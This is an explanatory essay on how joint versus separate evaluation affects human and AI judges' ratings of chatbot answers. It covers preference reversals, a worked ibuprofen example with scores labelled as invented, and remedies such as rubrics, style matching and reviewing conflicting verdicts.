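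### Matching the judgment to the use

Hsee and Zhang recommend choosing in the mode in which people will experience the result. Someone buying loudspeakers for a living room should judge each pair separately, because only one pair will be there. For a party dress, the buyer should compare options, because guests will compare the dress with others at the party.

They make an exception when the aim is something other than a good experience. A college admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should compare applicants, because doing so is more likely to identify them. It doesn't matter that each student will later attend classes without the rejected applicants.

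Chatbot answers resemble both the loudspeakers and the applicants in some ways. Users usually see one answer, so separate ratings seem a better guide to whether they will find its length and tone pleasant. A rater comparing two answers might reward a slightly warmer greeting that no user would notice. But a pleasant answer can still be wrong, and a user who doesn't notice the mistake may be satisfied with it.

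When judging accuracy, the rater should have whatever helps reveal mistakes, even if the user won't have it. A food inspector uses a thermometer even though diners don't bring one. A reference book or an expert can help, and so can a second answer if it contradicts the first or includes something the first leaves out.

A developer could therefore have people rate the style of each answer on its own and compare answers side by side to look for errors. Style would still affect the search for errors somewhat, since people in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed factual errors in assertive answers even when they had to mark errors specifically. Joint evaluation also matches how some users choose between answers, such as a programmer who asks for three versions of a function and picks one.

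This advice extrapolates from studies of chocolates and hypothetical book sales. To test it directly, researchers could train one model on separate ratings and another on comparisons, then give each user answers from only one model. They could measure whether users liked the answers and, for questions with a checkable result, whether the answers worked.

### What a reversal proves

Suppose raters prefer answer A when they see two answers together, but separate ratings favour answer B. If the answers' quality doesn't depend on how they are displayed, at most one of these rankings can be right, and both are wrong if the answers are equally good. The reversal alone doesn't show whether A is better, B is better, or they are equally good, and researchers often have no later outcome to check.

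Hsee and Zhang distinguish internal inconsistency, where a change that should not matter alters people's preferences, from substantive inconsistency, where people fail to choose what is best for them. An ordinary joint-separate reversal is evidence of the first kind. The chocolate experiment tested for the second by measuring how people felt.

A reversal in ranking is not even internally inconsistent if the second option supplied relevant information, as the other programmer may have done in the hiring study. The ranking can also change because the purpose has changed. For example, one dress may be better for a party and another for an evening at home.

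The verdicts may also conflict because the researcher counted the judgments differently, even though nobody changed their mind. Suppose 60 raters think A is better by 1 point and 40 think B is better by 3. A wins 60% of comparisons, but B's average score is 0.6 points higher. Hsee and Zhang considered this explanation for their chocolate result and judged it unlikely. It is still a concern for anyone who compares a chatbot's win rate with its average rating. Converting each rater's scores into a choice before counting would avoid the problem, but this requires the same person to score both answers.

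A reversal might also be random error, since Yagubyan found that an AI judge's verdicts on the same pair can vary. Before attributing a conflict to the evaluation mode, a developer should repeat the joint and separate judgments to see whether the conflict remains.

A reversal doesn't show that anyone exploited the judge. A chatbot that wins comparisons but scores only average when rated alone may have been designed to win votes, or it may have a real advantage that people can't recognise without seeing another answer.

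Neither joint nor separate evaluation is better in general, so a developer can't settle conflicts by always trusting one of them. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to hateful posts and found no significant difference in agreement between pairwise and pointwise judgments, partly because many models gave every reply the same score, which made every pair a tie. But one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged coherence better when it scored replies separately. Its agreement was 0.353 with scores and 0.245 with comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

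### A medical example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back. Two answers give the same correct dose. One is fluent and confident, while the other is plainer but includes a warning that anyone taking a blood thinner should speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The warning is needed because the person hasn't said what else they take.

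The table gives invented scores for a novice and an expert. A positive total means that the plainer answer is ahead.

| | Credit for the warning | Penalty for plain style | Plainer answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, answers seen alone | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Novice, answers seen together | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert, answers seen alone | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Expert, answers seen together | 3.0 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

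A novice who sees only the fluent answer has no reason to think that anything is missing (omission neglect). Seeing both answers makes the plain one look duller, but it also reveals the warning that the fluent one omits, so the novice's preference reverses. The expert already knows that the warning should be there, so comparison only makes the expert mark the plain answer down slightly more for its style.

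We know from medicine, not from the reversal, that the novice's joint verdict is correct here. Suppose instead that the question is whether to put a warm towel on a sore back, and the plainer answer adds a needless instruction to see a doctor first. A novice who can't tell a necessary warning from a needless one might give the same scores as before. The preference would reverse in the same way, but the separate verdict would now be correct. An expert would give the needless warning no credit and prefer the fluent answer in both modes.

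Agreement between the modes doesn't prove that a verdict is correct either. Another novice might regard the warning about bleeding as routine legal caution and give it only 1 point when comparing the answers. The plainer answer would then trail by 0.5 in joint evaluation and by 0.8 in separate evaluation, so this novice would favor the answer that leaves out the warning in both modes.

In the ibuprofen case, an expert judging one answer is more useful than a novice comparing two. But experts cost more, and the study of lawyers suggests that length can sway them too.

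### Giving judges a standard

If people misjudge an option because they have no standard of comparison, the simplest remedy is to give them one. The CD changer study supports this well, because adding a sentence about the range of distortion figures removed the reversal. A developer could similarly tell raters how long good answers to a given type of question usually are.

Supplying a standard is harder for qualities that have no familiar scale. Sample answers can serve as the standard, but they have not worked well for AI judges. Whitehouse and colleagues found that models that scored one answer at a time with graded examples identified the better of two answers 15.1 percentage points less often, on average, than models that saw both answers without examples. The gap may be partly because the human verdicts used to check the models also came from comparing pairs. Adding examples to the joint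 method made little difference in the one small model tested.

A sample answer may show what good writing looks like but not what the question requires. With a checklist that includes the warning about blood thinners, a novice could notice that an answer to the ibuprofen question omits it, even without a second answer for comparison. But the checklist would help only with omissions its author foresaw. In the study of lawyers, detailed rubrics also rarely separated excellent drafts from intermediate ones.

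### Scoring alone before comparing

Another remedy is to have people judge each option separately before they compare them. Hsee and Zhang describe three ways to choose between two pairs of loudspeakers. The buyer could switch between them with a remote control, listen to both in the same room but write down an impression of the first before hearing the second, or hear them in different rooms with a cup of tea in between. They expected the last method to lead to the best choice for use at home, but they did not test this.

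Some evidence on AI judges comes from PREPAIR, a method in which the judge analyses each answer alone before comparing them. It helped weaker models judge misleading answers but barely helped GPT-4o.

Remembering an earlier answer may change how people respond to a later one. In the framing study by Lawson and colleagues, people who had answered one version of a question tended to give a matching answer to the second. A rater who has given the fluent ibuprofen answer a high score might defend that score even after noticing that the warning is missing. A developer could avoid this by having one group assess each answer separately and another group read those assessments while comparing the answers. The second group might still defer to the first, so this method also needs testing.

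### Matching the style of the two answers

Developers can also remove differences in style before asking for a comparison. Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting a losing answer in a more assertive tone changed about a third of AI judges' pairwise verdicts. In a similar study of speech, Huo and colleagues found that the clip with the fuller sentence won between 57% and 85% of comparisons, depending on the model, although fuller sentences had no consistent advantage when models scored clips one at a time. A developer who wants to compare two voices should therefore have them read the same text.

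It is harder to change only the style of a written answer. Shortening the longer of two legal memos may remove mention of a risk the client needs to know about. The evidence that matching styles helps is also indirect. AI judges did well at comparing the personalised replies that Liu and colleagues had matched in style, but there was no unmatched version to show how much the matching helped.

Matching also has a drawback in training. If a developer removes every difference in tone and length, the comparisons no longer show which tone or length people prefer. A reward model trained only on such pairs could give a high score to an absurdly long answer because it never learned to penalise one. The developer would still need other data about style, such as separate ratings from users.

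### Recording both verdicts

A developer can also collect both kinds of judgment and review the pairs on which they conflict. The main difficulty is the number of conflicts. At the rates that Bansal and colleagues found, 10,000 pairs would produce 5,940 conflicts, but only 1,420 of those would have opposite winners. Starting with those 1,420 would cut the initial work by about three-quarters.

Conflicts may be just as common with AI judges. Huo and colleagues compared models' separate scores with their pairwise verdicts on the same clips with fuller or shorter sentences, and found correlations of only 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and about 0.10 for SQ-LLM. A finer response scale can be an easy way to remove some conflicts, as it was for Llama 3.1 70B, and repeating the judgments can identify those that come from random error.

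The reviewer then needs better evidence than the original raters had. Asking another novice to compare the two ibuprofen answers would only add another vote for the joint verdict. A pharmacist could say whether the warning is necessary, and if the answers were computer programs, the reviewer could test them. If the answers differ only in tone, the reviewer may have to choose between joint and separate evaluation based on what the answers are for.

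Reviewing only conflicts also misses every mistake that both modes share. The novice who dismisses the bleeding warning as legal caution prefers the fluent answer in both modes, so that pair would never reach the pharmacist. To find such cases, the developer would have to send the pharmacist a random sample of the pairs on which the verdicts agree as well.
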